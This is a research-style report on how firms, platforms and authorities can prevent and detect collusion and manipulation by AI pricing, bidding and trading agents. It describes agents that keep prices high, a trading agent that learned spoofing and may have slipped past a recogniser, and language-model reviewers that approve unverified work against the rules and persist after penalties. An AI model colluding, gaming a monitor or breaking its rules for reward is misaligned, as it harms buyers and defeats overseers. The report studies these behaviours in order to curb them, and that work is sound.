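The threat of a penalty gives a firm a reason to prevent collusion or manipulation, but it still needs to know what to change. It can change how its agent learns or what it rewards the agent for, and a platform or auctioneer can change the rules of the market. High prices have different causes (learned punishment, learning failure and habits that two agents formed while training together), so a change that works against one may do nothing about another.

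### Agents that abandon losing prices

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that two sellers can't keep prices high if both use learning rules that meet a fairly modest condition. Roughly, each seller must stop charging a price once another price would have earned more in almost every round so far.

More precisely, after t rounds, price b δ-dominates price a if b would have earned strictly more than a in at least (1 − δ)t of those rounds. With δ = 0.01, that means at least 99% of rounds. A learning rule is domination-avoiding if, for any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 small enough that the agent eventually charges δ-dominated prices in at most a share ε of all rounds, whatever its rival does.

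The table gives a seller's profit per 100 buyers, calculated from the demand formula, in a version of the 2020 market with only three prices.

| Own price | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.70 | Rival charges 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22.2 | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| 1.70 | 18.4 | 30.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.90 | 12.4 | 23.1 | 33.7 |

A price of 1.90 earns less than 1.70 whatever the rival charges, so both sellers soon abandon it. A price of 1.70 earns more than the lowest price only against a rival charging 1.90, when it earns 40.0 instead of 36.2. Once neither seller charges 1.90, the lowest price always earns more. It earns 22.2 instead of 18.4 against a rival at the lowest price, and 31.0 instead of 30.4 against a rival at 1.70. Both sellers therefore abandon 1.70 too, which leaves the competitive price.

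Game theorists call this procedure iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Nisan and Zerah proved that in any game with finitely many players and actions, if every player uses a domination-avoiding rule, the share of rounds in which anyone takes an eliminated action shrinks to zero. For two identical sellers facing this kind of demand, the procedure eliminates every price more than two grid steps from the competitive one, as long as the price list spans the competitive price. On the 15-price grid of 2020, it would eliminate every price above about 1.55.

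Many standard rules qualify, including every rule with no swap regret. Having no ordinary regret is not enough, as Nisan and Zerah prove with a market of size 1 in which costs are zero, every buyer buys from one of the two sellers, and the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in 100 rounds out of 101 and 1,000 in the other round. Each earns about 9.9 per round. The best fixed price near 10 would have earned about 7.1, and the best one near 1,000 about 9.8, so neither seller has any regret. A domination-avoiding seller would leave this arrangement, because a price of 8 earns more than a price of 10 in 100 rounds out of 101. Two real programs would need remarkable timing to raise their prices together like this. When the researchers ran two common no-regret rules in the 2020 market, prices moved to the competitive level.

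Q-learning sellers fail the condition because they add the value of the next situation to today's profit. Such a seller may keep charging 1.90 even though 1.70 would earn more today whatever the rival did. Memory alone does not disqualify an agent, since one that runs a separate domination-avoiding rule for each situation it recognises still meets the condition.

A firm might refuse to give up that foresight because it is valuable. Two sellers who both charge 1.90 earn about 50% more than two who both charge 1.47. Planning ahead also has honest uses. A shop may sell at a loss this month to win regular customers, and an airline may hold back seats for passengers who book late and pay more. An agent that rejects any price with poor immediate profits would do neither.

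The guarantee also requires both sellers to comply. If only one does and its rival holds a high price, both end up charging more than the competitive price, like the fast and slow sellers described earlier. The theorem also describes only the long run and includes no estimate of how many rounds that takes.

### Learning from prices nobody charged

Q-learning sellers can settle on prices well above the competitive level even without foresight. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates two sellers of identical goods that have no memory and care only about current profit, so neither can threaten the other. Each unit costs 2, buyers pay at most 10, and the competitive price is just above 2. The median final price was still 8.34, and none of the 100 runs ended with a price below 5.

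The reason is that an ordinary Q-learning seller updates its estimate only for the price it charged. Every estimate in this experiment starts between 10 and 20, which is more than any price can earn, so the sellers try one price after another. When a rival undercuts a seller, the seller earns nothing and its estimate for the price it charged falls by a tenth. An estimate that starts at 15 drops below 3 after 16 such rounds. If most estimates have fallen that far and both sellers happen to charge 8, they split the market and earn 3 each. That is more than either expects from any other price, so both stay at 8 permanently. A price of 7.90 would have won the whole market and earned 5.90, but the seller's estimate for 7.90 is still low from rounds when the rival was charging less.

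Asker and colleagues then let sellers calculate, after each round, what every other price would have earned. A seller's estimated earnings from charging 7.90 now climb towards 5.90, and the seller switches to that price. All 100 runs reached 2.13, a competitive price on this grid, within about 105 rounds.

This calculation requires the rival's price and a model of demand, which a firm may not have. A much cruder version uses only the fact that people don't buy more when a price rises. A seller that sold nothing at 8 can infer that it would also have sold nothing at 9, and lower its estimate of what 9 would earn without trying it. With this shortcut, prices ended between 2.03 and 3.84. Random experiments worked less well, with a median final price of 4.15 even when sellers were still choosing 40 per cent of their prices at random after 10,000 rounds.

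The improvement was much smaller when the sellers could remember the last round's prices and gave weight to future profits (δ = 0.95). The table gives median final prices, except where it shows a range.

| What the seller updates | No memory or foresight | Memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| Other prices, using the demand shortcut | 2.03 to 3.84 | 7.50 |
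| Every price, using full information | 2.13 | 6.25 |

Better updating therefore fixes the learning failure but still lets sellers punish price cuts. Full updating requires each seller to see its rival's price, which also allows it to punish a cut. The demand shortcut avoids this trade-off because it needs only the seller's own price and sales.

A firm has some reason to improve its software in this way. If two sellers are stuck at a price of 8, the first to discover 7.90 nearly doubles its profit, at least until the other responds. But once both have improved their software, each earns almost nothing, so two firms that understood this might prefer worse software.

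### A reward that discounts spoofing

The firm can also leave the learning rule alone and change the reward. Byrd did this with the trading agent that had learned to spoof, using the recogniser that scores an agent's last 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). When the agent closed a profitable position, its reward became

profit × (1 − score).

A profit of $1,000 from a sequence that scored 0.8 counted as $200. In a second version, Byrd left the reward unchanged and applied the score to the agent's choice of action. The program added each possible action to the recent history, scored the resulting sequence, and made the agent less likely to choose high-scoring actions.

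| Agent | Recogniser's score | Average daily profit | Average daily loss of traders who read the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hand-written policy | 0.000 | $517 | $1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | $158,853 |
| Learner without guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Learner with discounted reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Learner with discouraged actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

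The guided agents earned about a third as much profit as the unguided agent but avoided its rare, catastrophic losses, a trade-off that a firm might consider fair.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but acknowledges that spoofing here means a high score from the recogniser. The last column gives reason to doubt the conclusion. Traders who read the order book lost about 50 times as much to the guided agents as to the honest policy, and more than half as much as they lost to the hand-written spoofer. The guided agents may have found honest uses for limit orders that the honest policy lacked, or they may have misled those traders in a way that the recogniser, trained on a single hand-written spoofer, didn't detect.

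Byrd accepts that such guidance can inhibit only the behaviour it recognises, and suggests combining several recognisers. This would leave fewer gaps, but an agent rewarded for a low score will search for those that remain. Williams and colleagues' chatbots similarly learned to discourage travellers from booking in ways that the filter let through.

The formula is also weak because it shrinks the reward for spoofing but never makes it negative. Applied to the averages in the table, it would cut the hand-written spoofer's reward to roughly $7,700 a day, still about 15 times what the honest policy earned. It can steer an agent towards a less suspicious strategy only if that strategy also pays well. Subtracting a penalty from profit could make spoofing a losing strategy, but this would still depend on the recogniser detecting the spoofing.

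### Written prohibitions and enforced rules

With a language model, the easiest way to change the objective is to add a sentence to the prompt. The evidence on whether this works is contradictory, even for a single model. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, it lowered prices so far that each seller earned only about a tenth of the competitive profit, as calculated from the demand formula. Few firms would accept that voluntarily, and Keppo and colleagues warn that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction and that an authority may be unable to verify it.

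In another market, a prohibition seemed to make the same model collude more. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms decide how much to produce of two goods. Language models in such markets tend to divide the goods between them, with each firm specialising in one. The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated production was than in the competitive outcome. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other.

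The experiment had three conditions, with 90 runs each. The first had no rule. In the second, every prompt contained a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and mentioned possible monitoring. In the third, a program monitored the quantities and issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions.

Market division was severe in 50 per cent of runs without a rule, 44 per cent with the written prohibition and 6 per cent with enforcement. The average scores were 3.10, 3.02 and 1.82 respectively. Enforcement lowered the score in all six line-ups, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the written prohibition (3.60) than without a rule (2.93).

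The written rule probably failed partly because the agent has to recognise its own conduct as collusion. The notice also told each firm to maximise its own profit independently, so an agent that has never exchanged a message with its rival, and finds that one product earns more, can specialise in it and classify this as compliant. A price-setting agent can obey more easily, by charging less. In both cases, the prompt also instructs the agent to seek profit, and the agent receives its profit figure after every round but faces no penalty for breaking the rule.

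The comparison still makes enforcement look better than it should. The program fined firms for the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score the outcome, and its notices included advice to "diversify across commodities", which the written prohibition did not. Total profit fell by 16 per cent compared with the market without a rule, but the researchers attribute this partly to the fines, so it is unclear how much buyers gained. The program also issued 427 fines in 90 runs because firms kept breaking the rules, so the fines did not fully deter them.

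Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers competed in the 2020 market with the prompt that had produced the higher prices for Fish and colleagues. Some received a warning that somebody was monitoring the market. Others received no warning, but a hidden regulator reduced the profits they saw by

chance of detection × accumulated overcharge,

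where the chance of detection rose with the average price. Both parts grow when prices stay high, so a lasting overcharge costs much more than a brief one. In a last version, a third seller picked prices at random around 1.47.

| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
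| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The hidden damages worked by making high prices less profitable, although nothing in the sellers' notes clearly showed that they had noticed a regulator. By the end, the deductions took less than 5 per cent of profit. No real authority could copy this exactly, because it would have to know the competitive price and collect damages every round, whereas authorities actually impose cartel fines years later.

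The random seller led to the lowest prices, but only by taking customers, and somebody would have to run it as a real business. Unlike the third language model in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, it never goes along with the others' high prices.

The ranking is tentative because each condition had only seven runs. With Fish and colleagues' other prompt, which mentions that lower prices usually sell more, the unregulated sellers averaged 1.40, less than with the warning or the hidden damages. A firm could easily add that sentence to its prompt, but it would earn less if it did.

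### Platforms that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can influence prices without access to sellers' software, because it decides which offers buyers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) analysed rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices, first in theory and then by testing them on Q-learning sellers.

The simplest rule is for the platform to show only the cheapest offer. This makes undercutting more profitable, but it also reduces profits further in a price war, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose two sellers of identical goods share a profit of 20 at the high price. A seller that undercuts slightly earns almost 20 for one round and nothing afterwards, because a price war drives prices down to cost. Staying at the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ), so collusion holds whenever δ is at least 0.5.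 That is the same threshold as in the two-seller game at the start, where no platform intervened.

The platform can break this by continuing to feature the seller that cut its price first, for as long as that seller doesn't raise its price again. Its rival can then no longer punish it, so the undercutter earns almost 20 in every round instead of 10, which is better however patient the sellers are. Johnson and colleagues found that rules of this kind could lower prices even among very patient sellers who want to collude. In their simulations, the gains sometimes required a rule that took past prices into account and treated sellers unequally, because Q-learning sellers could otherwise take turns being featured and share the profits.

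Amazon usually features the cheapest offer, and Musolff's resetting sellers raised prices there anyway.

A rule that protects the first seller to cut its price may hide a newcomer with a slightly better offer, and where products differ, some buyers would have preferred the one they never saw. The platform also has to want lower prices. Asker and colleagues note that in Johnson and colleagues' study the platform could benefit from such rules, as buyers did. Not every platform would, since one that takes a percentage of each sale may profit from high prices.

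*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero et al., 2022) uses another learning agent to design a platform's display rule. The agent tries a rule, simulated sellers learn to respond to it, and the agent earns a reward based on how well buyers did. It learned rules that prevented collusion, and they kept working when the sellers' costs or behaviour differed from those in training. The rules it learns depend on the objective the platform chooses, and the same method would find rules that maximise the platform's commission if that were the reward.

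Both studies used sellers that learn by reinforcement. Keppo and colleagues point out that markets of language models differ in ways those studies did not consider, such as the wording of prompts, so the same display rules may not work there.

### Auctions that show the price needed to win

Colluding bidders in an auction keep prices low, at the seller's expense. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had Q-learning agents bid against each other repeatedly. The agents learned to bid well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the next-highest bid.

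Suppose an item is worth 100 to each of two bidders and one of them bids 20. In a first-price auction, the other does best to bid 21, because anything higher wastes money. The two can therefore return to low bids after a period of random experiments. In a second-price auction, the other bidder would pay 20 whether it bid 21 or 100, so it has no reason to keep its bid close to 20.

An auctioneer that prefers first-price auctions can tell bidders afterwards what bid would have won, as Google did when it adopted that format for online advertising. Suppose a bidder values an item at 100, offers 30, and learns that 41 would have won. It can calculate that a bid of 45 would have earned 55, a bid of 60 would have earned 40, and a bid of 35 would have earned nothing. Asker and colleagues made the same correction for untried prices. When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave bidders this information, bidding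 became more competitive, which suggests that the low bids were partly a learning failure. However, the same information could help bidders that plan ahead to spot and punish a rival that bids too high.

### Who would have to act

Most of these measures have to be adopted by someone who might profit from not adopting them. The clearest exceptions are auctioneers, who lose money when bids are low, and penalised sellers, who have no choice.

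| Measure | Who must act | Main cost | Cause of high prices it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination-avoiding learning | Every seller in the market | No planning ahead, even for honest reasons | All three, in the long run |
| Updating untried prices | Each seller | Data on demand, or a rough shortcut | Learning failure |
| Recogniser in the reward | The trading firm | About two thirds of profit in Byrd's test | None; it targets spoofing |
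| Written prohibition | The firm that writes the prompt | Anything from nothing to most of its profit | Unpredictable |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge | An authority | Estimating the competitive price, constant monitoring | Any, if the agent responds to lower profit |
| Featuring sellers that cut prices | The platform | Less choice, unequal treatment of sellers | Learned punishment |
| Second-price auctions | The auctioneer | Bidders must trust it not to invent a second bid | Drift back to low bids after experiments |
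| Showing the bid needed to win | The auctioneer | Reveals rivals' bids | Learning failure |

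## Testing and monitoring agents for collusion and manipulation

No preventive measure is reliable enough for a firm or an authority to stop checking agents. How much a check can reveal depends on the inspector's access. Anyone can collect public prices, while a seller's own records also show how much it sold at each price. With a copy of the agent's policy, an inspector can find out what the agent would do in situations that never came up. Language models also produce written reasoning, notes and messages that an inspector can examine.

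*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) points out that a price history is only one path through a policy. If no rival ever cut its price, the history can't show how the agent would have responded to a cut. Source code and training data contain more information, but firms keep them confidential, and a reader can learn little from a neural network's weights about how it will price. Written reasoning is easier to read, but it isn't as trustworthy. Garra's sellers, for example, responded to a hidden regulator with no clear sign of it in their notes.

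### Screening prices and bids

A screen is a statistical search for patterns that deserve a closer look. The obvious patterns are high prices and prices that move together, but both can have innocent causes, such as shared costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then. A screen for high prices also needs a competitive price for comparison, which depends on costs and demand that an authority can only estimate.

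A more careful screen removes the part of each bid that public information explains, then checks whether the remaining parts are correlated across bidders. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this screen to 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where 39 bidders competed to have their block of transactions added to the chain. The remaining parts of their bids were still strongly correlated. Even with pairs known to share an operator excluded, the screen would need a correlation threshold of 0.81, where 1 is perfect correlation, to flag only 5 per cent of pairs. Leaving out bidders that submitted at nearly the same times lowered the threshold to 0.50, but the screen would still miss coordination that produced weaker correlations.

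Collecting more data did not help. With thirty times as many auctions for the same pairs, the correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the observed correlation fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Some of the most similar bidders belonged to one operator, which may lawfully bid under several names. Nobody has established that all the others were honest, so undetected collusion may have raised the threshold. An authority would face the same uncertainty in most markets.

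### An audit of regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test for collusion that requires neither the competitive price nor the rival's records. It uses the seller's own records to estimate swap regret, the extra profit the seller would have made by replacing each price it used with a better one. A seller that colludes to keep its price high has swap regret because it gives up the profit from undercutting. Sellers with low regret pass the test.

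Suppose a shop charges €150 to a randomly chosen tenth of its visitors and €180 to the rest. The random choice makes the two groups comparable. The table shows the results after 1,000 visitors, with the profit calculated for two possible costs.

| Price | Visitors | Buyers | Profit per visitor if the cost is €100 | Profit per visitor if the cost is €130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €180 | 900 | 300 | €26.67 | €16.67 |
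| €150 | 100 | 70 | €35.00 | €14.00 |

If the product costs €100, the shop would have earned €8.33 more from each of the 900 visitors by charging them €150. Averaged over all 1,000 visitors, its regret is €7.50 per visitor. If the audit is meant to pass sellers with a regret of up to €2 and fail those with €4 or more, it should fail this shop.

If the product costs €130, however, €180 is the better price. The only regret comes from the 100 visitors who saw the lower price, and it averages €0.27, so the shop should pass. The regulator doesn't need to know the exact cost, but it has to choose a plausible range. It then uses the cost in that range that gives the seller the smallest regret.

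An audit that assumes too high a cost for a seller can miss high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two Q-learning sellers that usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At one seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, above an example limit of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate was about 0.003, so the seller would have passed. They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and requiring outside pricing software to log the cost each client enters.

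The 2025 version also covers prices that a seller never tries. The original audit required a seller to use every possible price occasionally, which is demanding for a shop that never charges €170. For an untried price, the 2025 version assumes the highest sales that the records allow. People don't buy more when the price goes up, so at most 70 per cent of visitors would have bought at €170, and at a cost of €100 that could have earned €49 per visitor. The shop's regret therefore looks higher until it tries €170 and finds that fewer people buy.

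The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. The audit adds a margin for error to the estimated regret, so that a seller can't pass by revealing too little. By the formula in the 2025 paper, the audit in the example would need about 40 million visitors for 95 per cent confidence. Even an honest shop would fail an audit run after 1,000 visitors. Hartline and colleagues admit that the requirement is large and think the method suits online markets with very frequent sales.

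### Can low regret still mean high prices?

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices can exceed the competitive level if only one seller has low regret. In their market, that seller used a no-swap-regret rule, so it would pass an audit that checks for low regret even though buyers paid far more than the competitive price.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that seller B, which drew its prices at random, would fail the audit because it could have earned far more by always charging slightly less than A. Low swap regret guarantees competitive prices only when both sellers have it, so the audit has to apply to every seller in a market. Exempting small firms, or people who set prices by hand, would remove that guarantee.

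Ordinary regret, which compares a seller's profit only with the best single price, is too weak a test. In an example from the 2024 paper, seller 1 can recognise buyers who would pay little. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

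A seller can also fail the audit without colluding. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, accepts that a seller who posts a high price to lead others upward looks the same as one who does not know the price is too high. The audit would fail both. Its defenders answer that good pricing software is easy to obtain, so the audit is something like a minimum standard of competence. That is reasonable for a seller who has missed a better price, but less so for one with an honest reason to give up immediate profit, because the audit counts nothing else.

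An authority using this audit, however, wouldn't have to determine why prices are high. The Q-learning sellers of 2020 could have earned more in a single round by cutting their prices. The audit would count that missed profit as regret, whether the sellers kept prices high because rivals would have punished a cut or because they had failed to learn.

### Testing agents in a sandbox

The regret audit needs records of real sales. A firm can run a sandbox test before release because the test uses a copy of the agent in a simulated market. Learning is usually switched off during the test.

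| Test | What the tester does | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Forced price cut | Makes one agent undercut for a round | Whether the rival responds, and whether that cut pays |
| Forced price rise | Makes one agent charge more for a round | Whether the response is specific to undercutting |
| New partner | Pairs agents that trained separately | Whether high prices depend on a particular pair |
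| Scripted opponent | Uses a rival with a known, fixed rule | Whether the agent cooperates with a rival that would punish it |
| Best reply | Calculates the most profitable response to a frozen policy | Whether any plan of price changes would pay |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran all five tests on Q-learning sellers and recommend making such tests standard before deployment. Their results suggest that testing only against scripted opponents could miss collusion. Against nine scripted opponents, the sellers' prices averaged 0.155 on a scale from competitive (0) to monopoly (1), compared with 0.67 against their training partners. One scripted opponent followed the "price low forever" rule from the two-seller game at the start. Of the 2,048 trained sellers, 77 per cent undercut it within four rounds and so lost its cooperation for good.

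An authority that tested each of these sellers against its own standard opponent would therefore have cleared most of them. It would have seen the high prices only by testing both members of a pair together. A firm can test its agent against copies of itself or against software it buys, but it can't obtain a competitor's policy, and competitors who exchanged policies might well be breaking the law. So the authority, or perhaps a platform that supplies pricing tools to many sellers, would have to run the paired tests.

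Once the authority has both agents' policies, it could use Eschenbaum and Meylahn's method. The tester records what the two agents would charge after every possible pair of last-round prices and draws an arrow from each pair of prices to the next. With three prices there are nine pairs. In a simple competitive case, all nine arrows lead straight to the low prices. In a simple collusive case, seven lead to the low prices before the path returns to the high ones, because a price war comes before the recovery.

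Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers, profits tended to be higher when more of these paths ran through a single bottleneck, with a correlation of 0.67. The tester needs no estimate of costs or demand. But Eschenbaum and Meylahn have no cutoff that separates colluding pairs from non-colluding ones, and they treat a bottleneck as a reason to investigate, not a finding of collusion. The forced price rise is another reason for caution, because many trained pairs go through a price war after any disturbance. The method also misses strategies that punish forever, although learning agents rarely settle on those.

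The number of situations to check grows quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. Two sellers with 15 prices and a one-round memory have 225, but three sellers that remember two rounds have more than 11 million. Hartline and colleagues make a similar objection to sandbox tests in general, that testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs and the real market may supply ones they didn't try.

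The authority also has to confirm that the firm deployed the tested version, and repeat the test if the agent keeps learning. It could publish one protocol with a pass mark and have firms upload their software, or design a test for each market. A published protocol is more predictable for firms, but an agent that passes in a standard market may behave differently among its real competitors.

Firms in the EU and UK already have to test trading algorithms, but a test for spoofing works only if the simulated market includes traders who react to the order book. Without them, an agent would have no reason to spoof.

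### Ending collusion that has already formed

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) compared the obvious remedies an operator could try after detecting misconduct, using pairs of language-model agents that check each other's work.

Each agent examines a piece of Python code and records whether it has a bug. Under the rules, it may approve its partner's work only on the basis of the complete log of what the partner did. These logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but a message holds only 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. However, an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the partner did the task correctly, and approving usually earns those points. Cahyono counts a round as collusive if both agents approve.

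Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 rewarded pairs, saved each pair's history after the second round of mutual approval, and resumed from it several times with one thing changed. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents approved.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
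| Reward stopped, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continued | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Removing the reward had little effect on two of the models. Replacing one agent after the reward had stopped did not stop the remaining agent from approving unverified work, which it did in 73 per cent (GPT-6-Luna), 99 per cent (DeepSeek) and 56 per cent (Gemini) of its verdicts. The replacement appeared completely successful only because the new agent always rejected. When Cahyono told the GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new, they approved just as often, and none of their 146 stated reasons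 mentioned the change.

While the reward continued, collusion often returned after agents were replaced. Mutual approval returned within five rounds in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 when both were new. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded again every time, with or without an experienced agent. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer ran a different model.

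Q-learning sellers mostly stop colluding when they meet a new partner. Cahyono suggests that the language models differ because they have learned from experience to accept a summary as sufficient evidence, whoever the partner is.

Deleting part of the agents' memory did not reliably stop collusion. Deleting the past chat ended collusion in GPT-6-Luna pairs, reduced it to 45 per cent in Gemini pairs, and left it at 100 per cent in DeepSeek pairs. Without the reasons given for past verdicts, the rates were 26 per cent for GPT-6-Luna, 100 per cent for Gemini and 99 per cent for DeepSeek.

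The last remedy was to repair the task by removing the message limit, so that complete logs could get through. Cahyono then planted faulty work, which the previously colluding agents accepted in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini, about as rarely as agents with no memory. This is encouraging, but the agents could now see the fault in the log, so they may have followed the evidence while remaining just as willing to break an inconvenient rule.

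Whether this conduct counts as collusion is also debatable, because nobody paid a higher price and obeying the rule meant rejecting sound work. Cahyono calls the first approvals a reasonable adaptation and treats their persistence as the problem. It remains unknown whether a price-fixing arrangement would persist under the same remedies. Two pilot experiments in simulated markets gave no usable answer because the new agents had no competitive behaviour to fall back on.

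### Conduct that belongs to the group

In Cahyono's replacement test, measuring the two agents as a pair hid what one of them was still doing. Inspectors more often make the opposite mistake and miss what agents do together, because they usually examine agents one at a time.

Suppose two bidders each offer 80 in half of all auctions and 100 in the other half. If their bids are independent, at least one of them offers 100 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 95 on average. If they always bid high together and low together, the seller receives 90 on average. Each bidder's own record can look the same in both cases. Xu and colleagues prove that a test of one bidder's record can fail to detect such coordination however much data it uses.

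Bidders might fall into this pattern just by using the same model. In an experiment with 20 language models, Xu and colleagues measured how the unexplained parts of the models' bids were correlated. The correlation was 0.053 between two copies of one model with different prompts, and almost zero between different models. The effect is small, and it disappeared when the researchers made the models' answers more random.

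Since lawful and unlawful coordination can leave the same trace, one proposal is for authorities to count how many independent decision-makers a market has. In one day of Ethereum data, 40 bidder names belonged to 23 operators. By a standard measure of concentration, the market resembled one with 15 equal bidders when counted by name, but one with between four and five when counted by operator. Such a count would show an authority that the market is less competitive than it looks, though it wouldn't prove misconduct.

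Developers publish few tests of how models behave in groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson looked at system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. As of August 2026, the only multi-agent evaluation in them was Vending-Bench Arena, the vending-machine competition, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. A model tested alone can't form a cartel, so the test gives little evidence of whether it would join one. Anderson adds that even if a test could draw the same behaviour out of a single agent, it would not show how a larger group develops.

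The number of line-ups to test is probably part of the reason. Lee's pricing experiment used four models in markets of four sellers and covered eleven of the 35 possible line-ups. With ten models, there would be 715. Testers can't safely skip most of them, because in Lee's results a change of partner could triple a model's profit gain or eliminate it.

### Records that a deployer should keep

Investigators can use these methods after the fact only if the deployer has saved what they require.

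| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Each price or order, the resulting sales or trades, and the probability with which the program chose it | Estimating regret, reconstructing a trading sequence |
| The cost figures and market data the agent received | Checking the assumed cost, finding out what the agent knew about rivals |
| A frozen copy of every version, with the dates it was in use | Repeating sandbox tests on the right policy |
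| The objective, the prompt and every change to them, with the name of whoever approved it | Tracing who chose the goal |
| Notes, messages and the rest of the agent's memory | Finding agreements and what kept them going |
| Test results and alerts, with who read them and when | Establishing what people knew |

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that when sellers change their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on which information their algorithms use to set prices. A log of prices alone would not show which information the algorithms used.

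Messages between language-model agents can be decisive evidence of collusion. Without the private messages between Anthropic's simulated sellers, an investigator would have seen only similar prices. A deployer that decides to wipe its agents' memory should therefore save a copy of it first.

The dates on alerts matter because liability can depend on when someone at the firm learned what an agent was doing. An authority could use a dated alert against the firm, which gives the firm a reason not to keep these records unless a regulator requires them.
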